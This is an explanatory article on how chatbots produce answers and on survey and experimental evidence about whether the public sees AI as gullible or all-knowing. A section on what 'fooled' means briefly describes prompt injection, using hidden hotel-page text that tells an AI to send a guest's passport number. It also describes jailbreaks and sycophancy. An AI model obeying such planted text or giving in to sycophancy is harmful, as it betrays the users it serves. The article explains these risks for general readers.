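# Public beliefs that AI is easily fooled or all-knowing, and the evidence on both

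## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what it means to fool one

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Most people use such a model through a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, a product that puts a chat window around the model and often adds web search, stored memory and filters. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many people think a child could trick a chatbot, many think it looks up the correct answer to everything, and some believe both. Whether either view is right depends on how a chatbot produces an answer and on what a person means by "fooled" or "all-knowing", each of which can mean several things.

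### One question, step by step

All current chatbots produce answers in much the same way. The account here largely follows the "minimal working model" that the psychologist Lin (2026) sets out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

Suppose a traveller types "Do I need a visa for Vietnam?" Software cuts the sentence into tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. In English, it is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The cuts may not fall where a reader would put them. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. Each token has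 a number, and the model receives those numbers instead of reading a word letter by letter.

The product sends the traveller's question to the model as part of the context, which is everything the model gets for one answer. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which a guide from the University of Virginia defines as a hidden prompt that sets rules of behaviour, such as tone or safety limits, for the whole conversation. Earlier messages follow, each labelled with who wrote it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* shows that the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore gets one long document that stops where a reply should start, and it continues the document from there.

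That document has a maximum length, called the context window. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to a working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, or roughly 790,000 English words by the rule of thumb above.

The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, "Yes" might get 0.6, "It" 0.3 and "No" 0.1 (invented figures; a real list is far longer). The 0.6 means that, given the model's training, a text like this one would continue with "Yes" about six times in ten, not that there is a 60% chance the traveller needs a visa.

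A separate rule then picks one token. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token. Many products instead draw one at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the invented figures become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "No" rarely appears. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and "No" appears nearly one time in five. Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to a chosen total. With the original figures and a total of 0.9, it excludes "No".

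The model adds the chosen token to the end of the context and calculates the next one, repeating this until the answer is complete. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the visible reply. These steps can be long even when the answer is one line, and the user may see none of them, although OpenAI bills its business customers for the reasoning tokens.

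A chatbot with web search will often use it to help answer a visa question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the product may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information. It rewrites the user's words into one or more search queries, and may send narrower ones after the first results come in. Stored details about the user can also shape the query. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants nearby, the search may go out as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The results are added to the context as text, and the model continues from there, token by token. The model still composes the answer, although many people believe that it retrieves a finished one from a database. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

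Filters may check the question before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. In some products the model can also output a command, which other software carries out before adding the result to the context. A model that can use tools in this way, for example to browse, buy things, send messages or run code, is called an agent. An agent could fill in the traveller's visa form and pay the fee.

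### Lin's four distinctions

Lin argues that slogans about AI tend to take one real feature of these systems and treat it as an account of the whole. "Just autocomplete" is one such slogan, and "proto-agents" errs in the other direction. Lin offers four distinctions to correct this, and all four matter for judging whether chatbots are gullible or omniscient.

One distinction is between the training objective and the deployed system. In pretraining, the long initial stage, developers adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9, and 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers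 that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass a check. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter that someone could remove. So "it only predicts the next word" describes the pretraining objective correctly but leaves out most of what determines how a product behaves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction by describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Lin illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics. Some of the censorship is also in the weights, which outside groups have edited to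 produce versions that answer. A user who tests only the app cannot tell how much of the censorship comes from the filters and how much from the weights.

Lin also distinguishes the learned distribution from a single sample. The model assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible replies, and the user sees one reply sampled from them. A screenshot of a silly answer proves that the answer was possible under that prompt and those settings, but not whether the same question would go wrong nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Likewise, a screenshot of a brilliant answer doesn't show how often the model would answer that well.

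Knowledge can sit in three places, which people easily run together. The weights hold a compressed and lossy residue of the training text, and they stay fixed while the chatbot is in use. The context holds the current conversation and whatever the product has retrieved. External stores, such as saved notes, files and logs, sit outside the model until software copies something from them into the context. A user who corrects a chatbot has changed the context, and perhaps a saved note, but the model that serves everyone else is the same as before. (Companies may train later models on users' chats, which is a slower and separate process.)

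Finally, Lin distinguishes competence at a task from agency. A model can use information appropriately across many tasks, and Lin is willing to call that functional understanding. Lin does not claim to settle whether such systems genuinely understand, but holds that they lack unified beliefs and intentions. This makes "fooled" an awkward word for a chatbot, because a person who is fooled acquires a false belief. It is safer to say that the chatbot's output would have been appropriate if the false claim had been true, or if the attacker had been entitled to give orders. A swindled person also usually becomes warier, but a chatbot's weights are fixed, so a trick that worked once can work again in a new chat until the developer changes something.

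### What "fooled" can mean

A chatbot can give a false answer even when nobody has tried to fool it. For example, a traveller asks an honest question and the chatbot names a consulate that does not exist. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, and its causes go back to the model's training. Like a misprint in an encyclopedia, it is an error that involves no trick. Hallucinations therefore don't show that AI is easily fooled, although people often cite them as proof.

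A trick question is different because its wording invites the wrong answer even though it contains no false information. "Which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or two kilograms of lead?" resembles an old riddle in which the weights are equal, and a model that follows the familiar pattern will reply that they weigh the same. Many people reading quickly would say so too. Most people probably picture this kind of question when they say that a child could fool a chatbot.

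A chatbot can also be fooled into accepting a false statement. The traveller writes, "Vietnam scrapped all its visas last month, so I can just go, right?", and the chatbot agrees. The cause may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy, or the chatbot may have taken the false claim from a web page its search returned. Developers can't simply train this weakness away, because a model that can accept new facts can also accept some false ones. Visa rules do change, so the traveller's statement might have been true, and a model that rejected everything absent from its weights would be useless for news.

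The last sense involves an input that someone has engineered to cause a failure. It has three common forms:

- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. A hotel's web page might carry white text on a white background that tells any AI reading it to recommend this hotel and send over the guest's passport number. The attack is possible because the page and the traveller's own request end up in the same context, as tokens.
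- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Here the user is the attacker: someone who wants a forged visa might ask for it as a prop for a film.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. The attacker might change a scatter of pixels in a scanned passport so that a person still sees the right nationality and the model reports another.

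Evidence about one kind of fooling is a poor guide to the others. A model that solves every riddle, including the one about feathers, may still obey the hidden text on the hotel page, and the reverse can also happen.

### What "all-knowing" can mean

The visa question also shows that the belief that AI is all-knowing combines two ideas, breadth and accuracy. Breadth is the number of subjects on which a chatbot can give a relevant answer, and accuracy is how much of its output is correct. A model trained on text from across the internet will produce an answer about entry rules for both Vietnam and Tuvalu. It can easily have breadth without accuracy, because generating fluent text on an obscure subject is no harder for it than on a familiar one.

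Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing is in its training data. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the company's models may not know of events after their cutoff. Knowledge of the months just before the cutoff can also be less reliable. For a model it released in November 2025, Anthropic lists training data up to August 2025 but "reliable" knowledge only up to May, probably because people go on writing about an event for months after it happens. Search can fill the gap when the product uses it and finds the right page.

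A chatbot may also need to know about the user. Whether the traveller needs a visa depends on which passport they hold, and the model's weights are unlikely to contain that for most private individuals. If the chatbot gets it right without asking, the product has supplied the detail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT's memory relied mainly on saved notes until April 2025, when OpenAI let it draw more widely on earlier conversations. The memory does not retain every detail, and users can switch it off. A chatbot that mentions last year's holiday can seem to know everything about a person when software has only copied one line from an old chat into the context.

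### Terms for measuring both

Average-case robustness is a system's average chance of responding correctly to the inputs people normally send. Worst-case robustness is its chance of responding correctly to the most damaging input an attacker could send. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 999 of every 1,000 customer messages properly but grants an undeserved refund in reply to one odd phrasing. Its average-case score is 99.9%, but an attacker who knows the phrasing can send it repeatedly. Because a chatbot's responses are partly random, an attacker can also retry a trick that usually fails. A trick that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

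Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated or perceived confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a chatbot attaches "I'm 90% sure" to each of a hundred answers about visa rules and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from accuracy, so a system that is right only 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but still an unreliable source of travel advice. The definition includes perceived confidence because most chatbot answers give no number, and readers judge confidence from the tone.

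Jagged capability means failing at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at tasks that people find hard. A model might solve a graduate-level physics problem and then miscount the chairs in a photograph. A pocket calculator is also jagged by this definition, since it can multiply ten-digit numbers but cannot tell a spoon from a fork. Nobody expects a calculator to recognise objects, though, because it does not hold a conversation.

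Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, as when the traveller books the flight relying only on the chatbot's answer. The perfect automation schema is the expectation that machines don't make mistakes, combined with the belief that a machine that does is useless. Someone who thinks this way might trust the chatbot completely until the airline turns them away at the gate, and then never use it again.

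## What surveys show about public beliefs

Americans' most common belief about how chatbots work is that they look up their answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The education scholar Mishra (2026) examined the responses in *How do people think AI works?*, using Searchlight's public dataset. Of the respondents, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", and only 28% chose the correct option, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought that the AI follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer.

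Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. People can't easily learn the difference from regular use, because a chat window looks the same whether the software has retrieved a reply or composed one.

The 28% may overstate how many people know the right answer. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. But guessing alone doesn't explain the results, since random guesses would have been spread evenly and the shares ranged from 6% to 45%. The database answer clearly appeals to people, and it is partly true. A chatbot with web search does look things up, and someone who had seen one list its sources might reasonably pick "database" as the nearest option. The mistake is in the words "exact answer", since the model still composes the text.

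People knew much more about what chatbots do than about how they learn to do it. In the same survey, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% chose the best answer for how AI systems learn to write, that they "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. If either were true, a false answer from a chatbot would come from a bad rule or a bad entry, which someone at the company could find and correct.

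The survey also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half (51%) knew that it means making things up. Another 21% thought that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but the gap is too small to mean much. Mishra concludes that the other half of the public does not know that AI can make things up. The question doesn't establish this, because a person can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the technical term.

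In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) used an open-ended question to ask 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Only 3% mentioned search engines, although someone who answers "ChatGPT" may still picture it looking things up.

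This survey came from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every US adult has a chance of being selected. This kind of sample, called a probability sample, represents the public better than a panel of volunteers, even when the pollster has weighted the volunteers' answers to match the population.

### Whether people think AI is smarter than they are

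In January 2025, Elon University in North Carolina asked a probability sample of 500 adults who use language models how smart the models are compared with themselves. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reports that 49% thought the models they use are smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought them "a lot" smarter. Another 18% thought the models about as smart as themselves, 20% thought them less smart, and 14% didn't know. Women were more likely than men to say "a lot smarter" (30% to 20%). The margin of error for the full sample is about five points either way.

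Believing that a chatbot is smarter than oneself is much weaker than believing it is all-knowing. Many people would say their doctor is smarter than they are and still expect the doctor to be wrong now and then. "Smarter" could also mean different things. A user might mean that the chatbot can discuss subjects as different as tax law and Tuvalu, that its answers are usually right, or just that it writes faster than anyone could.

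Of the same users, 70% were satisfied with the models' accuracy, but only 20% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is a loose measure too, because it depends on what a person wanted. Someone can be satisfied with a model's dinner ideas but never consult it about a drug dose. Rainie also asked whether the model people use most ever seems to act confidently, and 57% said it does.

### How far people trust what AI tells them

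Questions about trust would most directly reveal a belief that AI is always right, and several US pollsters have asked them using probability samples. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how much of the time people think they can trust AI-generated information. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation that runs a large survey panel, asked, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* covers the short AI-written answers that now appear above the links on Google and Bing. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), from a polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, asked how confident people are that information from AI is reliable and factual.

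| Poll | Who answered | Most trusting answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Almost all of the time: 3% | Most of the time: 18%; only some of the time: 49%; hardly ever: 27% |
| NORC, November 2025 | 1,090 adults | A lot of trust: 5% | Some: 45%; not much: 31%; none at all: 19% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Adults who had seen AI summaries, out of 5,153 surveyed | A lot of trust: 6% | At least some, including "a lot": 53%; not much or none: 46% |
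| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 adults | Extremely or very confident: 9% | Not very or not at all confident: 49% |

Hardly anyone chose the most trusting answer in any of these polls, even though nearly half of the public describes a chatbot as a machine that looks up exact answers. These results are compatible because a database can hold wrong or outdated entries, and a person may picture a lookup without having much trust in whoever compiled the data. Mishra suggests that the lookup idea leads people to trust AI more than they should. That is plausible, but if it were the main influence on trust, more than 21% of adults would probably trust AI most of the time.

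In NORC's poll, 50% of Americans trust AI, compared with 21% in Quinnipiac's, mostly because the polls classify the middle answer differently. NORC counts people with "some trust" as trusting AI, while Quinnipiac counts people who trust it "only some of the time" as doubters. These two groups are almost the same size, at 45% and 49%, and probably hold much the same view, that AI is accurate enough to be useful but wrong often enough to be a worry.

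Trust in AI also differs widely between people who use it and people who don't. In NORC's data, 50% of people nationally had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, but the share was 80% among those who used AI daily in their personal lives and 20% among those who never used it. Of those who never used it, 43% had no trust at all.

NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other, with familiarity building confidence. A single survey can't show that, because people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it. Quinnipiac's polls are some evidence against a strong effect of familiarity, because trust barely changed as use grew. The share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who trusted AI information most or almost all of the time went from 22% (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 21%.

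Trust did rise on a narrower question from AP-NORC, which asked how much people trust what chatbots tell them about the government. The share with little or no trust fell from 81% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust rose from 3% to 7%. Over the same two years, the share who never get such information from a chatbot fell from 69% to 51%.

Americans trust few sources of information about the government. In the same 2026 survey, 9% put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in businesses, 10% in podcasts, 11% in federal agencies themselves, 12% in social media, 20% in national newspapers, and 27% in public television and radio. Chatbots ranked lowest at 7%, but some of that distrust probably reflects a general suspicion of anyone talking about the government rather than a judgement about AI.

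AP-NORC also asked what makes people likely to consider information factual. It found that 49% were extremely or very likely to do so if scientists had verified the information, compared with 12% if friends and family thought it was true and 9% if an AI bot or agent had verified it. An earlier AP-NORC poll, which Fortune (2024) reported before that year's presidential election, found that 8% thought chatbot results were always or often based on facts.

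Users also give chatbots low ratings for accuracy on health, where an error can do real harm. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans get health information, and what do they trust?* (2026) found that only 18% of people who get health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the chatbots very convenient and more than 40% found the answers easy to understand. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, about half of those who used chatbots for health called the information really helpful. The two surveys defined users differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, people evidently find an answer helpful without rating it highly accurate. For example, a plain explanation of a lab result may be useful to a patient who intends to ask the doctor about it anyway.

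### Relying on answers without checking them

If people doubt what AI tells them, one might expect them either to avoid it or to check it. Many do neither.

Many people who use AI also distrust it. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51% of adults had used AI for research, and 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. These figures add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults must be in both groups, which is more than half of those who had used AI for research. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction "striking".

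The pattern also appears outside the United States. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Rwandan newspaper The New Times reported that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Regular use was lower in Australia, at half of the people, and the survey found low trust there too.

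Gillespie and colleagues also found that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. The figure on mistakes must describe people who use AI at work, and the one on checking probably does too, so neither should be applied to the whole population. The 66% could include workers who skipped the check once on a routine email as well as workers who never check at all.

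Figures on how often people check AI's answers are poor. Clear Spark Digital (2026), a company that publicised its own poll in a press release, said that 17.4% of American AI users always verify what AI tells them and that 78.5% of Americans had made a real-life decision based on it. This is weak evidence, and the 17.4% leaves out people who check selectively, such as someone who looks up every medical claim but no recipes.

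Only 20% of people in AP-NORC's poll said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, which is one reason people might not check. To check an answer about visas, for example, a traveller has to find and read the consulate's own page, which is most of the work they hoped to avoid by asking the chatbot.

In Elon University's survey, Rainie asked users whether they had ever "made a significant mistake or bad decision because you relied on wrong information" from a model. In total, 23% said yes, though most of them said it had not happened very often, and only about 11% said it had happened sometimes or a lot. Only half of the sample got this question, so the margin of error is about seven points. People can also report only the mistakes they noticed. Someone who never checks will notice fewer, so a low figure could mean that the answers were good or that the users were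 careless.

People may not mean what they tell pollsters, since it is easier to say they are wary of AI than to take the time to check its output. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human and the AI together, 14% wanted the human alone and 3% the AI alone. People who want a human involved even in that case will still paste an unchecked AI paragraph into a report at work.

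But people can say they distrust AI and still use it heavily without contradicting themselves. The trust questions were about AI information in general, and Quinnipiac's interviewers introduced AI as technology that creates text and images and makes decisions. Respondents may have been thinking of fake videos and machine-written junk on social media rather than a chatbot that had helped them with a cover letter. And answers that are right most of the time are good enough for many tasks, such as choosing a restaurant, where a mistake does little harm.

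People also use AI less for some purposes than for others. In the Elon survey, 68% of language-model users had used the models like a search engine, to find facts quickly. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did. The samples differ, since the Elon figure covers only users, and habit may keep people with their usual news sources as much as distrust does. Still, it is possible that people rely on AI more where they think errors matter less.

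What people say about trusting AI therefore poorly predicts whether they will check a particular answer. A person can sincerely believe that AI is often wrong and still accept its answer to a question about Vietnam, because they don't apply their general doubt to that answer. Experiments that ask people to judge actual answers can test this better than polls.

### Whether people think AI is easy to fool

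Pollsters tend to ask whether people trust AI, and much less often whether they think someone could trick it. The closest polls measure something else, and none reports what percentage of people believe a child could fool a chatbot.

One indirect measure of whether people think AI is easily fooled is whether they trust it to judge other people's claims. Verasight's *Trust in AI to fight online misinformation remains low* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, in which 67% trusted AI not much or not at all to identify false claims online and prevent their spread, and 28% trusted it at least somewhat. People who think AI is gullible should be among the 67%, but so should people who think that it is politically biased, that the companies behind it can't be trusted, or that preventing misinformation is censorship. The question also combines two tasks, identifying false claims and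 preventing their spread. Verasight is a polling company publishing its own results, and its survey deserves less weight than those from Pew or NORC.

AP-NORC's question about information verified by an AI bot or agent has a similar weakness. Two-thirds of adults (66%) said they were not too likely or not at all likely to consider such information factual. Most adults clearly distrust AI as a fact-checker, but the question doesn't show whether they expect it to be deceived or to make things up.

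Knowing about hallucinations is a worse substitute for believing that AI is easily fooled. The 51% in the Searchlight survey who knew the word knew that AI can produce false statements without anyone misleading it. Someone can believe that chatbots invent sources but would spot a trick question, and could be right about both.

Other questions ask the reverse, whether AI will mislead people. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability survey of 1,320 US adults from June and July 2026, found that 51% expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years, while 12% expected it to help. Heavy users were nearly as likely as everyone else to expect harm, at 49%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell an authentic video from an AI-made fake, yet 28% had shared a video that they later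 found out was AI-generated. These worries are about people being fooled, and they may fit better with a belief that AI is clever than with a belief that AI is easily fooled.

### What people think AI knows about them

A chatbot can also seem all-knowing by appearing to remember or know everything about its user. In the Elon survey, which has the closest questions on this, 69% of users said that the model they use most acts as if it "learns from its encounters with you" at least a small amount of the time, including 17% who said "much of the time". Another 14% said "not at all", and 17% didn't know. On a similar question, 81% said that it gives personalised answers at least occasionally.

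These figures don't necessarily show a misconception. The question was about how the model acts, not what people think happens inside it, and some products did save notes about their users. A user whose chatbot remembers a peanut allergy can reasonably say that it acts as if it learns. It would be wrong to think that the conversation had changed the model itself or that it retains every detail, but Rainie's question doesn't separate those beliefs from the accurate one. The share may well be higher now, since the survey took place in January 2025, a few months before OpenAI let ChatGPT draw more widely on past chats.

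Among people who regularly held spoken conversations with a model, 82% said that it acts as if it learns from its encounters with them, compared with 52% of those who never did. The regular speakers were also more likely to be satisfied with its accuracy (75% compared with 56%). Speaking aloud may make a model seem more like an acquaintance who remembers things, or people who already see it that way may be more likely to speak to it.

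In the Elon survey, 18% of users had looked up what the models say about them, and 23% had looked up people they know. When Rainie asked users whether using a model had ever compromised their privacy, 21% said yes and 24% didn't know. Far more of them were unsure about this than about whether they had been embarrassed or misled, which is understandable because users can't easily see where what they type ends up.

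Most adults expect AI to make personal data less safe, whether or not they use it. In a 2026 Pew survey reported by Good Morning America, 71% of adults said that AI will make personal information less secure. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years. The share was almost the same among people who had not used AI in the past month (68%), light users (69%) and heavy users (69%). Views of AI's overall impact on the country differed much more, with 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expecting it to be negative. Neither poll included a question about whether people believe that the chatbot has a complete file on them, and a person can fear a data leak without believing that.

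## How people judge an AI from its answers and its errors

A chatbot gives its answer in fluent prose, with reasons and perhaps a link. Experiments that show people actual answers reveal which of these features people rely on, and how they generalize from one answer to the AI's other abilities. Generalizing this way can lead to both popular views, that AI is easily fooled and that it knows everything.

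### What makes an answer convincing

A model that answers a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability, and the probability of the option it chooses is a fairly good guide to whether that choice is right. Users normally don't see this probability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information readers get from the wording alone. They gave exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. They recorded each model's confidence and had it write an explanation for its answer. US adults then each read 40 questions with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

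Very little of the information in the model's confidence reached readers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on the exam questions and 78% on the trivia. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one 59% to 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how accurate the answers were. This may be partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. To cover the range from low to high model confidence, they included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain as easily why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

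In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while its shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. People had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in bare answers, although length was not evidence that an answer was right. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (54% for long explanations, 57% for bare answers).

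The wording "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence in the model's answers, and "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's actual confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own exam answers were no more accurate, though, since most of them didn't know the subjects. Across the exam experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

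All three models are now old. Newer ones answer more of these questions correctly, so a reader who believes every answer will be misled less often, but will still believe the remaining errors as firmly as the correct answers.

Readers can check whether an answer contradicts itself without knowing the subject. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 604 people eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half were inconsistent. One inconsistent response said that it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities have banned diving there. People chose the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when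 it was not. Since a person who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time, the contradictions removed most of Theta's influence. Whether the response was true had no reliable effect. People agreed with Theta somewhat more when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), possibly because the wrong answer matched what they already thought.

Citations let readers check an AI's answer, but people can be satisfied by a citation without checking it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 students at a London university who thought aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in the Edge browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Nearly all of their beliefs about checking were sound. They knew about hallucinations and said that anything with real consequences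 needed a fact-check. Yet on factual questions they were usually satisfied if the answer included a link, whatever site it led to. One explained that if the answer gave the needed information, "I don't want to spend more time on it".

Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of the fact that one of the citations came from a National Health Service trust. The interviewer then asked what the page was about. It described a course called Sage and Thyme, which teaches staff how to talk to people in distress. The participant first thought the answer was still correct, because excessive bleeding sounded like a plausible drawback, and then began to have doubts.

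The study had only 20 participants, mostly young women, so it can't show how common this is. Polls could show that well-informed sceptics accept unchecked answers, but the study explains how they come to do so. When participants did check, they often used a search engine, although they believed that Copilot had got its answer from one. A second search can expose an invented fact, but if the top results are wrong, both the chatbot and the person checking it will repeat the mistake.

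### From one answer to a general belief

After people decide whether an AI's answer is right, they still have to guess what else it can do. They guess in a way they learned from judging other people.

Suppose a manager is interviewing a candidate who is equally likely to be an expert in accounting or a novice. The candidate misses an easy question that experts miss 1% of the time and novices 30% (all figures in this example are invented). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have produced this result. That gives 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 for a novice and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for an expert. Dividing 0.15 by the total, 0.155, gives a 97% probability that the candidate is a novice. If experts can answer 90% of hard questions and novices 10%, the manager should now expect this candidate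 to answer about 13% of them, down from 50% before the mistake.

A single success can be just as informative. If experts answer a certain hard question correctly 60% of the time and novices 2%, a right answer makes the candidate 97% likely to be an expert, and the manager can skip the easy questions.

Both conclusions are sound for people, because human skills build on one another. Someone who can prepare a multinational's accounts learned to add first and has kept adding ever since, so experts rarely miss the easy question. The 97% figure depends on their missing it only 1% of the time.

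A jagged system can miss an easy question and still get a hard one right, which breaks this link. An easy question might depend on individual letters, which a model receives only as parts of tokens. Suppose a strong model misses such a question 25% of the time and a weak model 30%. If a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, one miss raises the probability that it is weak from 50% to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. The miss is good evidence that the model will get similar questions wrong, but almost no evidence of how well it will answer questions about tax law.

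The manager's rule can lead to either popular belief, depending on which answer a person sees first. A brilliant answer about tax law makes it seem that the AI must also know simpler things, while a blunder over a riddle makes it seem that the AI can't be trusted with anything. If the person sees both, the success and the miss cancel exactly under the manager's figures, and the probability that the AI is an expert returns to 50%. The rule allows only for experts and novices, so it can't represent a system that is good at one task and bad at the other, which is what the two answers together show.

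Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, hypothesize that people treat an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans, and its successes on tasks that are hard for humans, as highly informative about its overall performance. They call this habit projection. In laboratory experiments, they found that projection distorted people's beliefs in predictable ways and could lead them to adopt an AI when they shouldn't, or not adopt one when they should. They also ran a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice, comparing unhelpful answers that resembled what a parent would have expected to hear with equally unhelpful answers that didn't. In an invented example, a parent who asks about a baby's sleep might get a useless reply about bedtimes or one about shoes. The less humanlike answers reduced trust in the AI significantly more, and people were less likely to use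 it again.

People expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, and they also expect it to make similar choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. For example, if people typically gave away $40 and GPT-4o gave away $60, a typical prediction might be $44.

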